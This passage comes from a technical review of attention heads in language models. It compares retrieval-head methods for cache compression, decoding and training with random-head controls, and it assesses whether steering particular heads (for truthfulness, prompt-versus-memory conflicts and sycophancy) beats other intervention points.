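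*RazorAttention* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) also tested a random choice of heads. Its own method runs the model on repeated random tokens, then selects the 14% of heads with the highest induction scores and the 1% that attend most to earlier copies of the current token. The selected heads keep their full cache. The others keep the first four tokens and the most recent fifth of the text, or the most recent 4,000 tokens if that is more. They also keep a "compensation token", whose key and value are the averages of the discarded keys and values. For long texts, the cache is about 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.32 of its full size.

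An alternative is to discard tokens that seem unimportant, but a later question may need them. In an example from Tang and colleagues, a method that kept the tokens relevant to the first question about a document answered that question but failed the next one. RazorAttention answered both because it kept the whole text available to its retrieval heads.

In the comparison with random heads, the heads without a full cache kept only the latest 4,000 tokens:

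| Heads that kept the full cache | Score on a question-answering task (%) |
|---|---|
| All | 46.9 |
| Retrieval heads | 45.5 |
| Random heads | 40.7 |
| None | 40.8 |

The retrieval heads recovered about three quarters of the loss, and the random heads recovered none. This clearly supports the choice of heads, although it comes from a single task. An induction test also identified nearly all of these heads, which fits the earlier evidence that retrieval and induction overlap.

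Both methods date from 2024 and fix their list of heads before processing the text. This may be a drawback, because *PeekKV* reports that the active heads change between reading and writing. Bick and colleagues' hybrid treats heads even more unequally, but it requires further training.

### Using retrieval heads to find the relevant tokens

Retrieval heads can still find the right passage when the model as a whole fails to use it. *DYSCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a puzzle about travel between cities. The prompt lists one-way connections, with exactly one leaving each city, and the model has to follow them for four steps. Each step only requires looking up the right line. Yet Qwen3-8B solved 57% of the puzzles with a 4,000-token prompt, 19% at 16,000 tokens and 1% at 32,000.

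At most steps, the correct connection was still among the 5% that the retrieval heads attended to most. But the share of attention it received fell sharply as the text grew, as one would expect from softmax. Ye and colleagues therefore let the retrieval heads choose tokens and then raise attention to those tokens throughout the model. For each new token, DySCO does the following:

1. It runs the model as far as the middle layers and averages the attention of a few QRHeads, the heads that attend from a question to the relevant passage. It blends this average with those from earlier steps.
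2. It ranks the tokens of the text by this average and selects the top ones that together receive 95% or 97.5% of it, up to a fixed maximum.
3. It runs the whole model, adds $\ln \beta$ to the attention scores of the selected tokens in every head, and generates the next token.

Adding $\ln \beta$ before softmax multiplies a token's weight by $\beta$ relative to the tokens outside the selection. If the selected tokens had a share $a$ of a head's attention, their new share is

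$$\frac{\beta a}{\beta a + 1 - a}$$

With $\beta = 2.5$, a share of 20% becomes 38%.

On LongBench v2, a set of reasoning questions about long documents, DySCO raised Qwen3-8B's score from 28.6 to 34.7 with texts of up to 128,000 tokens. It also raised Llama 3.1 8B's average on four recall tasks from 40.3 to 42.8. Sharpening all attention uniformly, much as Gao and colleagues had tried, raised that average only to 40.4.

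Ye and colleagues also varied how DySCO selects tokens in Qwen3-8B:

| Selection of tokens | City puzzle (16,000 tokens) | LongBench v2 (64,000) | Multiple-choice questions (128,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (normal decoding) | 19 | 43.4 | 61 |
| By random heads | 20 | 47.0 | 63 |
| Fixed after the start | 23 | 47.5 | 64 |
| By retrieval heads at every step | 33 | 51.2 | 66 |

On the city puzzle, almost all of the gain depended on using retrieval heads. On the other two tasks, random heads produced 40% to 46% of the gain, and Ye and colleagues suggest that these heads also carry a weak retrieval signal. Their LongBench v2 sample is small, with 264 questions across all lengths, so the 4.2-point advantage of retrieval heads there amounts to at most 11 questions.

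DySCO uses retrieval heads only to select the tokens, then changes attention in every head. The experiment therefore supports using retrieval heads as detectors, but it does not test the effect of raising attention in those heads alone. For one puzzle, Ye and colleagues show that the average attention of all heads was more spread out than that of the retrieval heads and ranked the needed line lower. A systematic comparison with all the heads in the same layers would be more informative.

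DySCO makes text generation about 1.7 times slower because each generated token requires an extra partial run of the model. When the prompt is much longer than the answer, it adds only around 5% to the total computation. On LongBench v2, DySCO improved performance when the model wrote out its reasoning but slightly reduced it when the model answered directly.

### Contrasting a model with a damaged copy

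Another way to change decoding is to compare the model's prediction with that of a copy that retrieves badly. Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *DeCoRe*, run the model twice for every token, once intact and once with its highest-scoring retrieval heads masked. They then favour tokens that the intact model finds likelier than the masked one does:

$$\text{score} = (1 + \alpha)\ln p_{\text{intact}} - \alpha \ln p_{\text{masked}}$$

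Suppose a document wrongly places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the task is to answer from the document. The intact model gives "Rome" a probability of 0.45 and "Paris" 0.50. Without its retrieval heads, the model relies more on memory and gives "Rome" 0.10 and "Paris" 0.80. With $\alpha = 1$, "Rome" gets a weight of 0.45² / 0.10 ≈ 2.0 and "Paris" gets 0.50² / 0.80 ≈ 0.3, so the model now answers "Rome". The main version of DeCoRe sets $\alpha$ to the entropy of the intact model's prediction, so the correction is stronger when that prediction is more uncertain.

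The masked copy makes the expected kind of error. The NQ-Swap test replaces the answers in its documents with different ones. On this test, masking ten retrieval heads cut Llama 3 8B's score from 60.6 to 42.9, while masking ten random heads gave a score of 61.4.

Gema and colleagues repeated DeCoRe with random heads in the masked copy. The scores below are for Llama 3 8B, and those for random heads are averages over several sets:

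| Task | Normal decoding | 10 retrieval heads masked | 10 random heads masked | 90 retrieval heads masked | 90 random heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap | 60.6 | 66.1 | 59.7 | 62.6 | 59.6 |
| MuSiQue, with documents and written reasoning | 69.8 | 74.5 | 69.4 | 70.9 | 70.2 |
| News summaries, factual consistency | 47.6 | 57.5 | 51.4 | 66.1 | 59.0 |
| MemoTrap | 65.9 | 68.8 | 69.4 | 74.1 | 66.9 |
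| TriviaQA, without documents | 56.6 | 56.4 | 55.4 | 52.3 | 52.1 |

Contrasting with retrieval heads works clearly better than contrasting with random heads on NQ-Swap and MuSiQue, where the answer is in the supplied text. It also works better on news summaries, but there random heads produce a substantial part of the gain. Neither helps on TriviaQA, where the model must answer from memory. Gema and colleagues conclude that retrieval heads may not play a primary role in recalling facts.

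MemoTrap tests whether a model follows an instruction when a memorised text points to a different answer. Masking ten retrieval heads worked no better than masking ten random ones, but an advantage appeared at 90. This gain is less impressive because, in another of the paper's experiments, disabling 100 random heads without any contrast raised the MemoTrap score to 74.7, slightly above DeCoRe's best. Disabling heads perhaps weakens the model's memory of the familiar text, which helps on this test.

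The best number of heads to mask also differs between tasks. The headline scores for Llama 3 8B match the best setting for each task in the paper's tables, so a user who had to choose one number in advance would probably see smaller gains. Masking also made instruction following worse. On prompts with checkable requirements, such as a minimum length, the model met every requirement 70.2% of the time without masking and 68.4% with ten heads masked, and the rate fell further when more heads were masked.

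When the document is separate from the question, an older method called context-aware decoding can be used, which weakens the comparison copy by leaving the document out. It scored 74.2 on NQ-Swap, compared with 66.1 for DeCoRe. DeCoRe also works when instructions and source text cannot easily be separated. But where the simpler method applies, masking particular heads may not be the best way to strengthen the influence of the text.

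Gema and colleagues also tested DoLa, which contrasts the model's final prediction with predictions read from earlier layers. It scored at most 61.0 on NQ-Swap and 65.3 on MemoTrap, close to normal decoding. Because DoLa doesn't disable any layer's attention, this comparison cannot show whether masking a whole layer would work as well as masking retrieval heads.

### Training on faithful and unfaithful answers

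DeCoRe needs two runs of the model for every token it writes. Training can build the contrast into the weights instead. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*, did this for paragraph-length answers based on several documents. Their method, RHIO, has three stages:

1. It masks a model's 100 strongest retrieval heads and collects the unfaithful answers that result.
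2. It trains the model on faithful and unfaithful answers, each labelled with a marker for its kind.
3. When the trained model answers a question, RHIO compares its predictions under the two markers and strengthens what is specific to the faithful one, with a formula like DeCoRe's.

The method depends on the masked model making realistic mistakes. Huang and colleagues classified errors by hand and found similar patterns in the masked and ordinary models. Incomplete answers were the most common error, followed by invented content. Masking more retrieval heads made Llama 2 models less faithful, while masking randomly chosen non-retrieval heads had no significant effect.

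An automatic checker rated how well the documents supported each statement in an answer. Across five sets of questions, RHIO raised Llama 2 7B's average from 73.0 with ordinary fine-tuning to 82.4, and Llama 2 13B's from 74.4 to 83.8. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, scored 82.3. But on one set, the share of expected claims that the 7B model's answers included fell from 47.9% to 42.1%.

The masking experiment supports masking retrieval heads to produce unfaithful answers. RHIO's final scores are weaker evidence for that choice, because the ordinary fine-tuning they are compared with lacks both the unfaithful examples and the contrast between markers. Training a version of RHIO on errors produced by masking other heads would show how much of the improvement comes from retrieval heads.

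### Preferring the intact model

Ma and Okazaki ran that kind of control with RetMask, a method meant to improve the use of long texts in general. They mask the retrieval heads (40 of 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B) and have the intact and masked models answer the same instructions. They then train the intact model to prefer its own answers to the masked model's, so the method needs no human or AI judge.

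In one training example, the instruction is to introduce a company named Chengdu Push Biotechnology. The masked model shortens the name to "Chengdu", the name of the city, and omits part of the street address. A copy with other heads masked gets both right.

The training method is direct preference optimisation. Let $y_w$ be the intact model's answer and $y_l$ the masked model's, and let $\pi_0$ and $\pi$ be the probabilities the model gives before and during training. The loss is

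$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the preference counts. If training doubles the probability of $y_w$ and halves that of $y_l$, the bracket is $\ln 2 + \ln 2 \approx 1.39$. The larger the bracket, the lower the loss.

Ma and Okazaki tested four models from three families on HELMET, a collection of long-text tasks that includes question answering, summarisation and citing sources. In the control, the rejected answers came from a copy with the same number of other heads masked:

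| Model | Text length (tokens) | Before training | Other heads masked | Retrieval heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8,000 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64,000 | 51.7 | 52.1 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8,000 | 53.2 | 53.0 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 64,000 | 45.4 | 46.8 | 46.8 |
| Olmo-3 7B Instruct | 8,000 | 43.7 | 42.9 | 45.5 |
| Olmo-3 7B Instruct | 64,000 | 25.0 | 23.2 | 25.6 |
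| Olmo-3 7B Think | 8,000 | 46.5 | 46.5 | 46.7 |
| Olmo-3 7B Think | 64,000 | 35.1 | 34.3 | 35.5 |

RetMask improved every model at both lengths and beat the control in every case except Qwen3 at 64,000 tokens, where the two tied. Most of the differences are small, and each comes from a single training run.

The clearest results are for Llama 3.1 with texts of 128,000 tokens, where RetMask raised the average score from 46.4 to 48.7. The control reached 47.2. Using rejected answers from a smaller model gave 47.5, so about half of the gain was possible without masking any heads. Retrieval heads had the largest advantage over other heads in ranking passages, where RetMask raised the score from 13.7 to 18.2 and masking other heads lowered it to 11.4. RetMask also raised the score for answers with citations from 3.1 to 5.3, a large relative gain but still a very low score.

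For Qwen3 at 128,000 tokens, it is not clear that retrieval heads did better than heads drawn at random from the whole model. RetMask averaged 45.6 with retrieval heads. With random heads, its average is 45.9 in one of the paper's tables and 45.4 in another, but the task scores in the second table average 44.9.

The training made the masked heads retrieve more. In Llama 3.1, their retrieval scores rose by an average of 0.051, compared with 0.001 for the other heads, even though the training examples were short, with prompts averaging 64 tokens. However, the method needed many examples. With about 10,000 instead of 294,000, the gain at 128,000 tokens shrank from 2.3 points to 0.5.

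Ma and Okazaki argue that RetMask works best when retrieval is concentrated in a few heads, as in Llama 3.1. If other heads can take over from the masked ones, the masked model gives better answers, and training has less contrast to learn from. This is plausible, but four models is a small sample, and Olmo-3 Think's scores are not comparable with the others' because it writes out its reasoning before it answers. Olmo-3 Instruct also fits the pattern only loosely, because its gain at 8,000 tokens was nearly as large as Llama's (1.8 points against 2.1) even though its retrieval is spread across more heads.

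Ma and Okazaki chose the control heads at random and do not describe matching them to the retrieval heads by layer. Retrieval heads tend to lie in particular layers, so some of their advantage over the control heads could come from their position rather than their function. Masking other heads in the same layers, or all the heads in one of those layers, would test this.

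## Does knowing a head's job make it the right place to steer a model?

Knowing a head's job can suggest where to steer a model, but it doesn't show that the head is the best place. Steering means changing a model's internal activity as it runs to change its behaviour. Researchers have made models more truthful, less deferential to users and more faithful to their prompts by steering a few heads. Steering tends to work best when researchers choose heads by testing the intervention on them, and a head that helps in one setting can have the opposite effect in another.

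Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, take the optimistic view that understanding heads now allows targeted control of models. The argument has four steps:

1. The head has a certain function.
2. Changing the head changes the behaviour that depends on this function.
3. Little else changes.
4. No other place in the model works better.

Ablation can support the first two steps. The third requires tests on other tasks and often fails if the head is polysemantic. The fourth requires a comparison with other places to steer, such as the residual stream.

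### Inference-time intervention

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tried to make LLaMA-7B, an early open model, more truthful. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. Their method has four stages:

1. Run the model on true and false answers, and record each head's mixture of values $r^h$ at the last token.
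2. For each head, train a linear probe, a simple classifier that estimates the probability that the answer is true as $1/(1 + e^{-\theta_h \cdot r^h})$.
3. Rank the heads by their probes' accuracy on held-out answers and select the best, typically 48.
4. While the model writes, add a fixed shift to each selected head at every new token.

The head's contribution to the residual stream becomes

$$W_O^h\,(r^h + \alpha\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h)$$

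Here $\theta_h$ is a direction of length 1, $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the head's activity along it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. If $\sigma_h$ is 0.2 and $\alpha$ is 15, the shift has length 3.

The best probe was 83.3% accurate, while many others did no better than chance. But other directions steered the model better than the probes' directions, which best separated true from false answers. Li, Patel and colleagues scored the model by multiplying the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so always declining to comment would earn a low score. The score rose from 30.5% to 34.8% with the probes' directions, and to 42.3% with directions from the average activity on false answers to the average on true ones. Random directions gave 31.2%.

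In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the method raised the score from 32.5% to 65.1%. The loss on ordinary text rose from 2.56 to 2.92, which makes perplexity about 43% higher. LLaMA-7B's accuracy on other knowledge tests did not fall, and on MMLU it rose from 35.7% to 40.2%. However, when both methods used 5% of the questions, putting example questions and answers in LLaMA-7B's prompt scored higher than steering (49.5% against 43.5%).

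Shifting only selected heads worked better than shifting every head, which scored 35.4%. Selecting the same number of individual activations, without regard to heads, scored 39.2% and raised the loss on ordinary text to 4.01, compared with 2.41 for selected heads. These comparisons did not include randomly chosen heads.

The method is also less tied to heads than it looks. Because the shift is the same for every text, Li, Patel and colleagues point out that it amounts to adding one constant vector per layer to the residual stream:

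$$v = \alpha \sum_{h} W_O^h\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h$$

The choice of heads determines which vector the model receives and in which layers. The vector does not change where the selected heads in the same layer attend, so its effect need not come from those heads doing the job that their attention patterns suggest.

### Selected heads against random heads

A probe shows that a head's output contains some information, but not that the model uses it. Recent studies comparing selected heads with random ones have had mixed results.

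*ChainSearch* (2026) steered models on an artificial reasoning task by shifting the activity of selected heads. Choosing the heads whose activity best separated the two kinds of reasoning steps had no consistent advantage over choosing random heads. Reversing the direction of the shift made no consistent difference either, so the problem may have been the directions rather than the choice of heads.

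*What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) tested sets of 100 heads in models that read both images and text. The selected sets gave the image three to six times as much attention as random sets from the same layers. But steering the selected sets had an effect within the range seen when steering the random sets.

Selecting heads worked better in *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026), which chose heads for their causal importance to judging directions in images. It steered one head in a Gemma model, seven in Ministral and 12 in InternVL. This improved directional judgements by more than the variation between runs. Steering random heads mostly did not, but those heads came from the whole model rather than from the same layers as the selected heads. Steering the selected heads also affected answers to general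 questions about images, and steering them too strongly made the directional judgements worse.

These studies use different models and tasks, but they suggest that a head's causal effect is a better guide to where to steer than its attention or the information in its output.

### Memory heads and context heads

A prompt might state that the capital of Poland is London and then ask for the capital. The model can answer "London" from the prompt or "Warsaw" from memory. A developer may want the model to use the prompt when it contains newer information and memory when the prompt is false.

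Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, looked for heads whose output directly favours either the answer in the prompt or the one the model had memorised. They then multiplied a head's values by a constant, where 0 disables the head and a negative number reverses its output. In Pythia-1.4B, multiplying head 15.7 by −0.7 made the model give the prompt's answer 86.2% of the time, up from 26%, and the memorised answer 4% of the time, down from 43%.

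Steering the other way was harder, as amplifying the same head raised the share of remembered answers only from 43% to 50%. The intervention also failed on CounterFact, a set of facts about many subjects, where the model gave fewer answers of both kinds and more invalid ones. The head's weights mainly promote geographical words, so it probably supplies geographical knowledge rather than controlling the use of memory in general.

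Small changes to the prompt can have effects just as large. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the behavioural tests on 31 models. In Pythia-2.8B, inserting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers taken from the prompt from 29% to 93%. In Qwen3-14B, rewording the question changed the share of answers taken from memory by up to 95 percentage points. Because the balance between prompt and memory shifts so easily, a large effect from one head is weak evidence that the head is a special control point.

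In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) used path patching to find two groups of heads: memory heads, which promote the remembered answer, and context heads, which promote the prompt's answer. Averaged over eight models, zero-ablating context heads raised the use of memory from 49.7% to 93.7%, while zero-ablating memory heads raised the use of the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%.

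The heads Jin and colleagues found using capital cities also worked for other facts, but less well. In GPT-2 XL, removing context heads raised the model's use of memory from 59.2% to 97.9% for capitals, from 42.2% to 74.4% for official languages, and from 41.5% to 53.1% for continents. The researchers did not test how removing heads affected the models' other abilities.

### Heads that change sides

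The division into memory heads and context heads depends on the prompt. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, compared two kinds of conflict in Gemma-2B. In one, a single sentence gives the false answer. In the other, a coherent passage supports it. They took the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the prompt's answer in the first kind, and removed them in the second:

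| Head removed | Change with a false sentence | Change with a false passage |
|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| 15.6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9.3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 13.5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

Two of the four had the opposite effect. (The paper calls these "context heads", but by Jin and colleagues' definition, heads whose removal helps the prompt's answer are memory heads.)

Interventions that help separately can also work against each other. With a false passage, the probability of the remembered answer was 0.03. It rose to 0.24 when Li, Chen and Tong combined the three best interventions, but only to 0.14 when they combined the best ten.

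They explain this with a two-layer model whose second-layer head both performs induction and recalls facts. Let $C_1$ be the head's attention score for the token that completes the repeated pattern and $C_2$ its score for the subject of the fact. If $C_3$ and $C_4$ are the strengths with which it writes the two answers, the prompt's answer wins when

$$e^{C_1} C_3 > e^{C_2} C_4$$

If $C_1 = 3$, $C_2 = 2$ and the other two are 1, the prompt's answer outweighs the remembered one by about 20 to 7. Disabling the previous-token head in the first layer removes the match that induction needs, so the second head now supports the remembered answer. An experimenter who also disables the second head, because it supported the prompt's answer in the intact model, loses the remembered answer as well.

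Their own method, JuICE, selects heads whose scaling helps, or at least does no harm, in every kind of conflict. It runs the model once to record these heads' outputs, then runs it again and adds scaled copies of them. The correction therefore comes from the intact model. The table gives the percentage of correct remembered answers, averaged over six kinds of fact:

| Model | Method | No conflict | False sentence | False passage |
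|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | None | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| Gemma-2B | Ablation, as in Jin and colleagues | 61.2 | 41.1 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2B | JuICE | 79.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 82.5 | 25.9 | 0.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | Ablation, as in Jin and colleagues | 80.6 | 82.0 | 54.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | JuICE | 82.2 | 82.5 | 83.0 |

In the column without a conflict, ablation lowered Gemma's score by 17 points on questions the model could otherwise answer, while JuICE did not lower it. A version of JuICE with only one run scored 59.4% and 52.7% on Gemma's two kinds of conflict, so both the selection of heads and the second run seem to help.

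Some heads do keep their role across tasks. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) studied prompts in which some examples are wrong. In Qwen3-4B, two tasks shared 10 of the top 20 late-layer heads involved in following the wrong examples. Ablating the ten heads of this kind found on one task improved performance on the other by an average of 3.8% across models. The two tasks shared only 4 of 20 heads that were sensitive to the conflicting evidence itself.

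### Where the extra attention comes from

Some methods steer a model by changing where its heads attend, but a head that attends more to one token must attend less to others.

*Don't Lose Focus* (2026) studied steering that changes heads' queries. In ordinary tasks with about 250 tokens of context, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of the attention. Steering often moved attention away from these tokens, more so as the steering got stronger, and performance on ordinary tasks fell.

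An intervention can also steer a model in an unexpected way. *Inherited Heads* (2026) steered audio models towards one segment of a recording by raising its attention scores. Only 17% of the attention that the segment gained came from the other segments, while 42% came from the prompt and 41% from the attention sink, the position that heads attend to when nothing matches. The study did not test whether changing attention to the sink alone would also have steered the models.

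### Where a fact is stored and where editing works

Even if a component produces a behaviour, editing a different one may be a better way to change that behaviour. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found this for facts stored in GPT-J. They located each fact with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", they added noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" so that the model no longer predicted Seattle. They then restored the original outputs of a few MLP layers at a time and measured how much of Seattle's lost probability came back.

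Next, they edited the weights of one MLP layer to give the fact a new, false answer, and repeated this for different layers. If facts were easiest to change where tracing found them, tracing results and edit success should be positively correlated. Across 652 facts, the correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual layer for such edits, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

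This editing method succeeded more than 96% of the time in every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict. But the result also held for other editing methods. Even when Hase and colleagues designed the editing task to resemble tracing, the tracing results explained only about 3% more of the variation.

The result may not carry over to heads. Hase and colleagues tested only MLP layers, and they rewrote weights to change one fact at a time, whereas steering changes a head's output on every text. But their suggested explanation could also apply to heads. All components write to the same residual stream, so a change in one layer may override information from another. For instance, function vectors come from heads but work when added directly to the stream.

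The explanation applies best to general tendencies that a fixed vector can influence, such as truthfulness, and less well to retrieval. A fixed vector can't supply a passphrase that appears only in the prompt, so in a standard transformer some head has to carry it to the answer.

Hase and colleagues think tracing measures where a model carries information, which is a different question from where a change would have the most effect, so they do not conclude that tracing is wrong. Researchers can measure the effect of a change directly by selecting heads according to how they respond to the intended intervention, as JuICE does. This answers much of the objection, but it also makes a head's job less important in deciding where to intervene, because the same test can select a head whose job nobody can describe.

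### Heads compared with the residual stream

A common way to steer without selecting heads is to average the residual stream over each of two sets of examples and add the difference between the averages. *LocUS* (2026) points out that this difference reflects every way the two sets differ. If the positive film reviews in the examples are also longer, it may represent length as well as sentiment. *LocUS* therefore restricts steering to heads that write in directions related to the intended property.

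Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, compared the two places directly. They studied models that answer a question correctly and then give a wrong answer when the user expresses doubt. They trained probes on heads, MLP layers and the residual stream, and steered each along its probes' directions. The table shows how often a correct first answer became wrong:

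| Intervention | Gemma 3 4B (%) | Llama 3.2 3B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Heads, random direction | 45.1 | 42.7 |
| MLP layers | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| Residual stream | 41.2 | 44.2 |
| Heads | 34.4 | 25.0 |

Steering the heads worked best in both models, even though a probe on Gemma's residual stream was 99.6% accurate. So a place where a property is easy to detect is not necessarily a good place to change it. First-answer accuracy hardly changed in Llama and rose slightly in Gemma, so steering did not simply make the models worse at answering.

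The evidence is stronger for Llama than for Gemma. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 164 questions, which would mean Gemma's reversals went from 35 of 86 correct answers to 31 of 90. On MMLU questions, steering Llama's heads worked about as well as the instruction to stay truthful (58.8% against 58.3%).

The comparison shows that vectors built from the heads' probes worked better than vectors built from the residual stream's probes. It does not show that the residual stream is a worse place to intervene, because a fixed shift to the heads is equivalent to adding a constant vector to the stream, as with inference-time intervention. Genadi and colleagues also varied the number of heads and the strength of the shift, while their residual-stream tests changed individual layers.

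*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) studied models that had learned two contradictory facts in training. Intervening on 30 heads at a time, roughly as many as one layer contains, changed the model's answer more reliably than intervening on a whole layer. With JuICE, the success rate on artificial biographies ranged from 83.9% in Qwen3-4B to 99.4% in OPT-2.7B. This is good evidence for choosing individual heads over layers, although the heads could come from several layers at once.

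Residual-stream steering can also work without the heads in the layer where it acts. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) examined vectors trained to improve a model's reasoning. Near the end of one model, a vector added after the attention step worked as well as one added before it. In another model, the same test did not show whether the vector bypassed the heads or worked through several of them together.

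Whether a single head is a good place to steer a model may depend on the task. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports results on two tasks in which a model has to keep updating a stored state. In both, steering along one or two directions in the 3,584-dimensional residual stream was enough to change the state. In one task, cutting a single attention link in layer 22 removed 94% of the effect. In the other, no single component accounted for more than 24% of the effect, and cutting four links together removed 68.7%. The second task can therefore be steered through one or two directions in the residual stream, but no single head would have the same effect.
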